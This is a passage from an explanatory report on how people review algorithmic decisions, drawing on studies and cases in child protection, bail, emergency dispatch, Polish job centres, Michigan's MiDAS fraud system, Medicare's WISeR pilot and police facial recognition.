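The difference between staff and tool arises partly because the tool alone would have led to investigations of more children overall. But the relative gap was also smaller when staff used the tool. A Black child was then 16% more likely than a white child to face an investigation, whereas under the tool alone the figure would have been 36%. Staff prevented the tool from widening the gap, but the gap remained about the same as before (first row).

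It is unclear whether the tool alone or staff using it were more accurate. The original study found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, and staff using it were right for 46.5%. With the corrected data, staff did better, at 50.4% compared with 48.4% for the tool alone. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion from the comparison. The study also counts a decision as right if it agrees with the later events that the tool tries to predict, such as removal from home, and the decision to investigate can itself affect whether those events happen.

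### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies don't show whether children ended up safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) comes closer, with a randomised trial covering 4,681 children reported to child protection in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and had to agree on whether to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of households, the teams could also see a risk score like Allegheny County's. They did not have to look at it, but their notes show that they did in at least 73% of cases.

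Children in the households with a score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which narrowly met that standard (p = 0.046). The number of children who suffered the most severe harm fell by 60%, although the researchers had not planned that test in advance. They found no clear change in removals from home or in repeat reports. Together, these results are good evidence of a benefit, but its size is uncertain.

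The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so they did not achieve this result by following the score. Instead, they chose different families to investigate. Investigators found an injury in about 11% of cases with the score, compared with 6% without it. Among the children the teams did not investigate, later harm was lower than in the control group, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

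The score summarised a family's history, which staff could otherwise learn only by searching old records. It contained nothing about the new allegation. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with this summary, teams paid more attention to siblings, custody and what had changed since earlier reports. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

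The trial therefore shows that the score improved the staff's decisions. It is less certain that staff using the score made better decisions than the software would have made alone, because no group of families had decisions from software alone. State law requires staff to investigate some allegations however low the score is. Grimon and Mills instead simulated a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. They made assumptions that favored the software, for example that children investigated by staff but not selected by the software would have been no worse off without an investigation. Under realistic assumptions, staff with the score still did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

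The score may have reduced racial disparities in investigations, but the evidence is limited. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-risk Black child than another low-risk child, while the rates were similar when teams had the score. However, only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. In the simulation, following the software alone would have meant investigating Hispanic and low-income children more often than staff did, without reducing harm any further.

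### Judges who depart from bail scores

Bail judges face a similar task. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and on what terms, often with a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The judge also has information that the score leaves out, such as what the defendant says in court.

It is hard to tell whether a judge was right to depart from the score, because nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used the fact that courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore receive similar defendants, so the behavior of people whom only lenient judges release gives some idea of what defendants jailed by strict judges would have done. They estimated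 that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random, while the other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

Overrides can also be unfair. In Kentucky, a score was meant to encourage judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise research by Alex Albright, who found that judges overrode these recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the score more often. Both patterns widened the racial gap after the score was introduced. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky found that releases rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits.

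A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. Imai and colleagues (2023) studied 1,891 cases. In about half of them, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. The score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. A later analysis of the same trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) found that the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would generally have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge. Grimon and Mills point out, however, that the trial tested only one judge, who may have been one of the better ones.

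Judges may also depart from a score for reasons unrelated to prediction. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia were often lenient when sentencing young people, even though the risk assessment rated them more likely to reoffend. This leniency counts as a mistake if judges are assessed only on how well they predict reoffending. But many people think the young deserve less blame, and a score can't show whether a judge was wrong to act on that view, because it only predicts reoffending.

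### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise it quickly so that a bystander can start chest compressions. Copenhagen's emergency service tried software that analysed calls and alerted the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest. Blomberg and colleagues (2021) reported a randomised trial of the software in *JAMA Network Open*.

The software flagged 5,242 of about 169,000 calls. Dispatchers saw an alert for roughly half of the flagged calls, chosen at random. Of the flagged calls that proved to be cardiac arrests, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without one. The difference could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from these figures puts the alert's effect on recognition between about two percentage points worse and seven points better, so the trial does not rule out a useful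 gain.

On its own, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests across all calls, compared with 77.5% for unaided dispatchers, but it raised many more false alarms. Only about one in eight of the calls it flagged in the trial was a cardiac arrest, so dispatchers had good reason not to accept every alert. They also had little room to improve on the flagged calls, since they already recognised nine in ten of the arrests without help.

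The software could have helped most with the cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed, but its alerts rarely changed dispatchers' decisions in those cases. It is unclear whether dispatchers distrusted the alerts, saw them too late or had already made up their minds. More trust in the alerts might not be better if it meant sending ambulances to many more false alarms, although a missed cardiac arrest does far more harm than a wasted journey.

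### Why some reviewers add to the machine

The clearest difference between the better and worse results is whether people had information that the software lacked. Child-protection staff in both counties knew about the current allegation, which was not included in the software's data. In the Commission's experiment, people and software had the same facts, and in Copenhagen both worked from the same call. Angelova and colleagues also found that the judges who beat the algorithm were more likely to use relevant information that it lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking details.

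Grimon and Mills suggest that giving an algorithm more data does not always help if a person makes the final decision, which matters to buyers of software. A score based on fewer kinds of data leaves staff with a clear area in which they know more than the algorithm. But withholding data that would make the predictions much better is hard to justify unless staff use that knowledge.

Extra information can also mislead. A judge hears relevant facts but also sees the defendant's manner, and may not know which of the two predicts anything. People need feedback to find out. In follow-up interviews, professionals from the Commission's experiment complained that they did not learn how their decisions or the AI's had turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data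 on their performance and possible biases.

The case for feedback is sensible, but none of these studies tested it by comparing reviewers who received feedback with reviewers who did not. Feedback is also one-sided in many public services. A judge may learn that a released defendant committed a crime, but can't learn that a jailed defendant would not have. Such feedback could simply make judges stricter.

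Expertise does not always help people use a machine's advice well. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from another person. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Bail judges are experts too, but expertise seems to help when experts are better than the machine at an identifiable part of the task and know which part it is. The Colorado teams were trained on this point before the trial, with examples of high-scoring families they should not investigate and low-scoring families they must investigate.

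A reviewer's own biases are harder to deal with, because a reviewer who can correct a machine can also favour people like themselves. The Colorado teams may have had some protection against this because no single member could decide a case. When teams had the score, larger ones improved more in fairness on some measures. However, the county did not assign people to teams at random, so the larger teams may have differed in other ways.

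## How screens, time, authority and incentives shape review

The Colorado social workers reviewed risk scores in meetings where they could argue about each family. Many other reviewers work through a queue alone, with a recommendation already on the screen and a button for accepting it. Their employers chose that arrangement, and changing it is easier than changing how people think.

### Judging before or after the machine

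People who see an answer before they have considered the question tend to start from that answer, which psychologists call anchoring. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases, with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made their judgments less accurate, particularly if they saw it before giving their own view.

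Wrong suggestions can mislead professionals too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023, *Radiology*) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the very experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%.

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's answer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests this for non-urgent work in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). But when Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*, those who committed to an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When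 they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

In the earlier cost calculation, judging first probably raises both d, the chance of catching a wrong output, and f, the chance of overturning a right one. It therefore suits tasks where reviewers have information the software lacks, such as the child-protection calls, better than tasks where the software is usually more accurate. The extra step need not slow review, since the veterinary radiologists who judged first took no longer overall.

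A screen can also sway officials without recommending a decision. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warns that a label such as "potential fraudster" or a score in red suggests guilt before the official has read the file. If officials work down a list sorted alphabetically by place, they are also more likely to investigate someone in Amsterdam than someone in Zoetermeer.

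A score can change officials' priorities as well as their predictions. Green and Chen (2021) had 2,140 members of the public make simulated decisions about bail and government loans. Seeing a risk assessment improved their predictions, but it also made them give risk more weight. A housing official who sees a fraud score may similarly give more weight to fraud and less to what would happen to a tenant who lost her home.

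### Pauses and explanations

Some screens make it harder to accept advice without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these "cognitive forcing" designs on a task in which people replaced ingredients to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. The designs required people either to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, to wait for it to appear, or to click to ask for it. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they still followed some.

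People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An agency that chooses software by staff preference could easily end up with the screen that helps reviewers catch the fewest errors. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so they may least help the reviewers most inclined to accept recommendations without checking them.

The evidence is mixed on whether explaining an automated recommendation helps people review it. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Bansal and colleagues (2021) also found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

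In maze experiments with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did reduce overreliance when they made checking the AI's route much easier than solving the maze unaided. Differences in how easy the AI's answers were to check probably account for some of the disagreement among studies. An explanation such as "shared address: high importance" gives the housing official a reason to believe the software but no way to test it. A link to the bank statement that listed a man at the tenant's address lets her see that the statement is two years old.

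Confidence scores have a similar limitation. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing people the scores helped them judge when to trust a model, but didn't by itself make the final decisions more accurate. In Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions, small technical changes altered what the scores meant, which is another reason for caution.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

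Many systems fill in the machine's answer as the default and ask for a reason only if the reviewer changes it. The reason may be useful to whoever reads the file later, but asking for one only when the reviewer disagrees makes agreement the easier choice.

Selective checking makes this much worse. Suppose an official suffers 10 units of blame whenever a supervisor discovers her mistake, and writing a reason costs her 0.2. Supervisors check every override but only one in ten acceptances. If she thinks the machine is wrong with probability p, accepting its answer costs her p × 0.1 × 10 = p on average. Overriding it costs 0.2 + (1 − p) × 10. She is better off overriding only when

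p > 10.2 − 10p, or p > 92.7%

If supervisors also checked only one override in ten, the cost of overriding would fall to 0.2 + (1 − p), and the threshold would fall to 60%. The form accounts for the ten points still above 50%, and the uneven checking accounts for the rest of the original gap. An official who is 80% sure of an error would correct it if checking were even, but would let it stand under the uneven arrangement.

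Real officials don't make this calculation, but experiments suggest that what they are held accountable for affects how they review. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Asking reviewers for a brief reason when they accept a recommendation, as well as when they reject one, would encourage accuracy instead of agreement. The Dutch draft moves in this direction by saying that reviewers should be able to justify either choice.

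Requiring reasons does not always make people defer to recommendations. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommended release terms, yet they gradually returned to their old habits. A judge can easily meet the requirement with a few stock words, and has less to fear from a supervisor than a clerk does.

### What reviewers want from their screens

In a newer study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's marking of student tests, then sketched the screen they would have liked to use. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each.

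Many reviewers tried to check every answer the AI had marked, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and check those areas, or to concentrate on borderline marks. Some also liked to pick answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find mistakes. Reviewers wanted to know exactly what their job was, how the AI had reached its marks and what their own work contributed. They also wanted to be able to talk to other reviewers.

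The resulting framework has 12 design considerations, which draw on research into what makes work motivating. Nobody has yet shown that reviewers catch more errors when using screens built on them. The participants' frustration is still informative, because they were experts with a clear marking scheme and an interest in the task. They did not have time to read 82 answers properly, and a better screen could not have changed that.

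### The staffing sum

A city can calculate in advance whether its reviewers will have enough time. Suppose its software flags 600 cases a day, and two reviewers each have six hours to review them. They can spend an average of 1.2 minutes on each case. If reading a file takes ten minutes, the 600 cases take 100 hours, and the city needs 17 reviewers.

| Review of each case | Minutes needed per day | Reviewers needed |
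|---|---|---|
| A glance (1.2 minutes) | 720 | 2 |
| The main documents (3 minutes) | 1,800 | 5 |
| The full file (10 minutes) | 6,000 | 17 |
| The full file, read separately by two people | 12,000 | 34 |

These numbers are minimums. If holidays, illness and training keep reviewers away on 15% of days, reading every file once takes 20 people. The calculation also leaves out phone calls, such as the one needed in the case of the tenant whose brother lives at her address.

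With only two reviewers, the city could read 72 files in full each day, or 12% of those flagged. It could instead spend one minute on every case and use the remaining 120 minutes to read 12 in full. Which is better depends on how many errors a person can spot in a minute. If reviewers can spot very few, the quick look at the other 588 cases adds little beyond a signature, and the city would do better to choose its 72 cases carefully and say openly that software decided the rest.

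A short review can be enough when the question is simple. The EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a photo shows a person driving than to judge whether the driver is committing an offence. Queensland's camera reviewers make a similarly simple check when they discard obvious false alarms.

Some real reviews have been far shorter than 1.2 minutes. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed that account, saying the process sped up payment for routine tests and didn't deny anyone care, since it took place after treatment.

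More time seems to help reviewers. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) found that people given longer to decide were better able to depart from an AI's wrong suggestion. But time only helps if managers let people use it. According to the EDPS, many staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme processed debt notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

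Time pressure can also cancel out the benefit of a well-designed screen. A 30-second forced wait would take up more than 40% of a 1.2-minute review, and reviewers who are behind would probably use the wait to work on the previous case.

### Poland's clerks and the computer's category

Between 2014 and 2019, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. People in the second profile got the widest choice of help, such as training and subsidised jobs. People in the third, who often had an illness, a disability or an addiction, were in practice offered little. The software calculated each person's profile from 24 answers. Eight were already in the person's records, and a clerk entered the rest during an interview. The clerk could then accept or change the result.

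Clerks in Poland rarely changed the automated decision. Early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* showed them overriding it in just under one in 100 cases, and later research found a rate below 4%. They mostly said they lacked time to consider the decision, but they also feared trouble from supervisors if someone questioned it later.

Staff had reason to fear correcting the system's profiles. Their handbook said that the system recorded every change, and only changes required a written justification. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, one clerk recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides, and that staff had no clear guidance on when to make one.

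The software's accuracy is unlikely to explain why clerks made so few changes. The labour ministry adjusted the scoring formula until about 60% of people fell into the second profile and 20% into each of the others, rather than basing it on a statistical estimate of people's chances of finding work. It later changed the target to 70% and 15%, which by its own estimate would move more than a tenth of unemployed people into a different category even though nothing about them had changed.

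Clerks did not think much of the tool either. In an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. Many clerks accepted results they had little faith in, so automation bias in the usual sense of trusting the machine too much can't fully explain why they accepted them.

*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes some staff who worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. A clerk who knew which answers led to which profile could enter the ones that produced the result she wanted. This may have helped the person in front of her, but it hid the disagreement from anyone studying the overrides. Staff therefore had more influence than the official override rate showed, and the ministry had hidden that influence by making open corrections risky.

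In a later study of the same system, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, groups what shaped the clerks' oversight into four kinds of factor:

- Policy. The ministry wanted staff to have the final say but also wanted standard decisions, and it recorded their corrections.
- Organisation. Caseloads were heavy, and local managers decided how welcome an override was.
- Professionalism. Clerks differed in how far they saw the category as their own decision to make and defend.
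- Technology. The software offered fixed answers, produced a finished category and asked for a reason only from those who rejected it.

The four headings are hers, but the Polish details under them come from the wider evidence on the scheme. These factors explain why a single fix might have achieved little. For instance, training clerks to spot bad profiles would not have helped a clerk whose manager had forbidden changes.

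Poland abolished profiling in 2019 after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the ministry, should have specified which data the tool could use. The clerks' formal power to overrule the tool had little effect on whether it was kept.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Poland's clerks paid a price for disagreeing. In Michigan, the agency as a whole stood to gain when the machine found fraud.

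The state's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and sent people a questionnaire when the two did not match, often through an online account they no longer checked. If they did not answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any official reading the case. They then owed the benefits back, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and interest.

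The agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

People seem to have helped a good deal. If both groups had started with the same mix of cases, 85 of every 100 suspects would have been innocent. For the final error rate to be 44%, staff who kept all 15 real fraud cases would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 innocent people, or about 86%.

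But nobody assigned the cases at random, and those that reached a person may have differed from the start, for example because the claimant had replied. "Some human involvement" can also mean anything from a full investigation to a brief look. Even with a person involved, the agency wrongly accused about 9,900 people of fraud, so the lower figure does not show that oversight worked well.

Michigan's agency had little financial reason to check its fraud findings more closely. Its income from fraud cases rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year, according to a 2018 report in *IEEE Spectrum*. The figures managers watched would therefore have looked excellent while the system was failing, though this doesn't show that any official approved a false accusation for money. Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later agreed to pay $20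 million to settle a lawsuit.

### Medicare's pilot and the clinician's signature

An American health pilot combines a financial incentive with a required human signature. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, has traditionally paid for most treatments without approving them in advance. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states, in which private companies use AI to help check requests for selected treatments, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis.

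Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, and some of those treatments probably did patients no good.

The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality measures. Under the routing by outcome described earlier, software can help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one.

The clinician works for the company that earns money from the refusal. Suppose the company keeps 15% of savings and the software recommends refusing a $10,000 operation. If the refusal stands, the company earns $1,500. A careful 20-minute review might cost it $50, and if the clinician then approves the operation, the company also loses the $1,500.

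Medicare has some protections against this. Doctors can resubmit a refused request, and poor quality scores reduce what a company earns. Paying a flat fee per request would remove the reward for refusing but still reward speed. Protection would be stronger if clinicians with no stake in the savings re-read a random sample of refusals and Medicare took back several times the fee for each wrong one.

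Total savings can't show whether the pilot is working, because a wrongful refusal saves as much as a justified one. The share of refusals that doctors overturn on appeal would be more informative, but it leaves out patients who give up. The pilot also needs to record how long clinicians spend on each refusal, because a doctor's name on a refusal, as at Cigna, doesn't show that the doctor reviewed it carefully.

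### The moral crumple zone

When a review like this fails, the person who signed is the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame and, in Elish's words as quoted by EDPS, "protects the integrity of the technological system".

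In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators faulted the driver for not paying attention and Uber for not doing enough to make sure its drivers did. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

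Uber's safety driver was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job and she could have done it. But Uber had given one person a long, dull task of the kind Bainbridge warned about, and relied on her to do it perfectly. A housing official with 1.2 minutes per case has a stronger excuse. If she approves a wrongful refusal, the file will show her name and when she approved it, but not that she had 299 other cases that day.

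Blame of this kind also makes future reviews worse, because officials who expect it will protect themselves. The safest choice for them depends on where they work. Polish clerks kept the category the computer assigned. A child-protection worker might order needless investigations, because people notice a child left in danger more than a family investigated without cause.

Reviewers should still bear some blame for mistakes, because people in Skitka's experiments made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy. A fairer rule would hold reviewers responsible for what they could have done with the time and information they had, and managers responsible for providing both.

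### What the European and Dutch authorities advise

After a failure, EDPS wants organisations to look for the root cause, such as the number of alerts or the design of the screen, before they blame the operator. It also advises giving reviewers enough time, real authority and training that includes examples of the system's mistakes. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns this advice into questions for EU institutions to ask themselves, such as whether operators have a maximum workload per shift and whether they can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

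The Dutch authority published its final guidance in July 2025. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) describes the guidance as practical help with people, technology, process and governance. The earlier draft contains several concrete ideas, such as mixing randomly chosen people into the cases the software selected, so that reviewers can't assume the software selected everyone on the list. According to the draft, monitoring reviewers can also discourage them from questioning the algorithm. Neither authority's document is binding, unlike the laws it helps organisations follow.

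The advice on training has reasonable support. EDPS cites research on simulated process control in which people who experienced the system's failures during training were less prone to automation bias. Experiments also support the advice to let reviewers judge first. Agudo's experiments are better evidence for this than the study the paper cites, by Gaube and colleagues, which tested how wrong advice affects doctors rather than when they should see it.

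The evidence for using a second reviewer is weaker than it looks. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with serious effects. Its 2025 paper cites Jan Schikora's laboratory study of this "four-eyes principle", but that study was about bribery and found that people acted more corruptly when two of them had to decide together. In flight simulations, Skitka and colleagues found that pairs were as likely as individuals to follow a wrong automated instruction. Double reading of mammograms finds extra cancers, which suggests that a second reviewer helps most when the two work separately and neither can rely on the other to catch mistakes.

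There is good reason to expect workload limits to improve review, but no specific limit has been tested. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says there is no ideal review time because it depends on the decision, and suggests going through the process with reviewers to see how long they need. A city that finds each file takes ten minutes to review could set a limit of 36 files per six-hour shift, then check whether reviewers catch more errors than they did at 300 per shift.

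There is hardly any experimental evidence for the right to halt a system, but Robodebt is a strong argument for it because the scheme continued through years of successful appeals. The EDPS goes further, saying that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be used until it is fixed. By that standard, Michigan should have switched MiDAS off, no matter how many innocent people its staff cleared.

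## From a computer alert to a police stop or arrest

Michigan's unemployment staff could take days over a fraud file, but when a camera flags a face in a crowd, officers may have less than a minute before the person walks away. A mistake can lead to someone being searched or handcuffed. The operator who compares the images and the officer on the street may be able to prevent that, as may a detective, a witness and a judge in slower cases. They give much less protection if each relies on the previous person's answer.

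### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a camera scans 60,000 faces in a day and raises one false alert for every 6,000. Five people on the police watchlist walk past, and the software detects four of them. Police receive about 10 false alerts and 4 true ones, so about 71% of the alerts are wrong, even though the software misjudges fewer than one passer-by in 5,000.

This happens because so few passers-by are wanted. If 50 wanted people had walked past and the same software had detected 40, 80% of the alerts would have been right. An officer therefore can't tell from the software's error rate alone how far to trust an alert.

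Larger watchlists also produce more false alerts, because each extra face is another chance of a false match. When Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's software in 2023, it found about one false alert per 6,000 faces scanned with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and one per 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000.

Police can reduce false alerts by requiring a closer match, but they then miss more wanted people. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) compares this choice with medical testing, where designers often accept more false positives to avoid missing an infectious patient, and professionals then examine each case. The comparison works for policing only if the later check is reliable and does little harm to the person checked. An armed stop does not meet that condition, although a second blood test usually does.

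### London's early trials

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live facial recognition and reported on them in 2019. They could analyse 42 alerts. Operators rejected 16 of these and judged the other 26 credible enough to act on. Officers lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. The software had matched 8 of the 22 correctly and 14 wrongly.

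If all 16 rejected alerts were false, the operators caught 16 of the 30 known errors. This check was useful, but nearly two-thirds of the people stopped had still been misidentified. Fussey and Murray called officers' readiness to trust a match a "presumption to intervene".

The police calculated an error rate of about 0.1% by dividing false alerts by all faces scanned. Both calculations are valid. The police figure measures a passer-by's risk of a false alert, while Fussey and Murray's measures the chance that officers have stopped the wrong person.

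### London's latest figures

The results are now very different. Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. According to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the cameras scanned more than three million faces in that period and raised ten false alerts. Two other London trials scanned about half a million faces each:

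| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Croydon, six-month pilot with fixed cameras | Over 470,000 | n/a | 173 |
| Rail police trial | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

At the rates in the first row, scanning 60,000 faces in a day would produce 0.2 false alerts and about 19 arrests. If most of those arrests followed a correct match, the great majority of alerts must have been right. The false-alert rate is about one-fiftieth of that in the example above, and the cameras found wanted people more often.

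The rail trial shows how much the second factor matters. It cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). Its false-alert rate was very low, but that is of little use if the cameras find nobody the police need to arrest. *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (SC Media, 2026) reports that Croydon's cameras scanned fewer people and led to 173 arrests.

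These figures leave out the wanted people the cameras missed. They also depend on police discovering that an alert was wrong, which they can't always do if the person disappears into a crowd.

Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Metropolitan Police said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. But even a small sample can be informative, and whether this imbalance is significant depends on who walked past the cameras. If everyone scanned had the same risk of a false alert and 40% of them were Black, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people only about 1.2% of the time. If half were Black, the figure would be 5.5%. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because a Black passer-by may be more likely to resemble someone on a list with many Black faces. That could produce an imbalance even if the software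 were equally accurate for everyone.

### What London's rules leave to officers

Britain has no statute specifically for police facial recognition. The force relies on its general powers, on human rights and data protection law, and on its own policy. Under that policy, officers decide whether to stop a person after an alert.

Critics object to both the scale of the scanning and its errors. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, called the scanning mass surveillance and disputed that the cameras mainly find serious wanted criminals. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, argued that the force lacked clear legal authority and that the technology disproportionately affected Black and brown communities (London Assembly, *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause*, 2026).

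The Metropolitan Police has since won a judicial review of its use of facial-recognition cameras. It said the judgment confirmed that it was acting lawfully, and reported making more than 2,100 arrests with the technology. It plans to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, but critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) say it is "rushing ahead" of regulation.

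The force says that none of the ten false alerts led to an arrest. This is good evidence that officers' checks worked at that point, but a stop can be harmful too. Police stopped Shaun Thompson, one of the people who brought the judicial review, near London Bridge in February 2024 after a false match. Thompson, a volunteer with a knife-crime prevention group, says they held him for nearly half an hour and asked for his fingerprints even though he had shown them identification.

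### When police search stored photographs

Detectives also use facial recognition after a crime, to compare a picture of the suspect with a database of stored photographs. The search typically returns a list of the closest faces. If the culprit's photograph is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, and the person at the top may still look very much like the culprit.

The best-known early case is that of Robert Williams. In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit, and the state police ran a still from the shop's video through face-recognition software, which ranked an old driving-licence photograph of Williams ninth among its candidates. A detective put a photograph of Williams in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft, and she picked Williams. In January 2020, officers arrested him in front of his wife and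 daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and new rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. They need independent evidence against a person before putting that person's photograph in a line-up.

Another Detroit case had a different result in court. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for ten hours. The software had listed her as a possible match, and the victim had then picked her photograph from a line-up. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the judge called her arrest and time in jail "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed her lawsuit against the officer who prepared the warrant.

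In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar lawsuit continue. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Osorio accuses the detective, Ryan Kilmer, of relying solely on a facial recognition match.

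Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the US constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which often protects officials from being sued personally. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the ruling doesn't establish what he did, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case this early generally assumes that the plaintiff's account is true. This is also one trial judge's ruling, and other courts may disagree.

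The *Osorio* and Woodruff rulings could encourage detectives to show the software's candidate to a witness before making an arrest. A detective who arrests someone on a match alone may have to face a trial, and a witness's identification looks like a second piece of evidence, even if it adds very little.

Robert Dillon is suing police in Florida over his arrest for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The ACLU, which represents Dillon, describes him in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) as a commercial crabber who had never been to that city. Facial recognition software suggested him as a match, and a witness then picked him from a line-up. Dillon told police he had been more than 300 miles away, but they used the software match as their key evidence against this alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest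 on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

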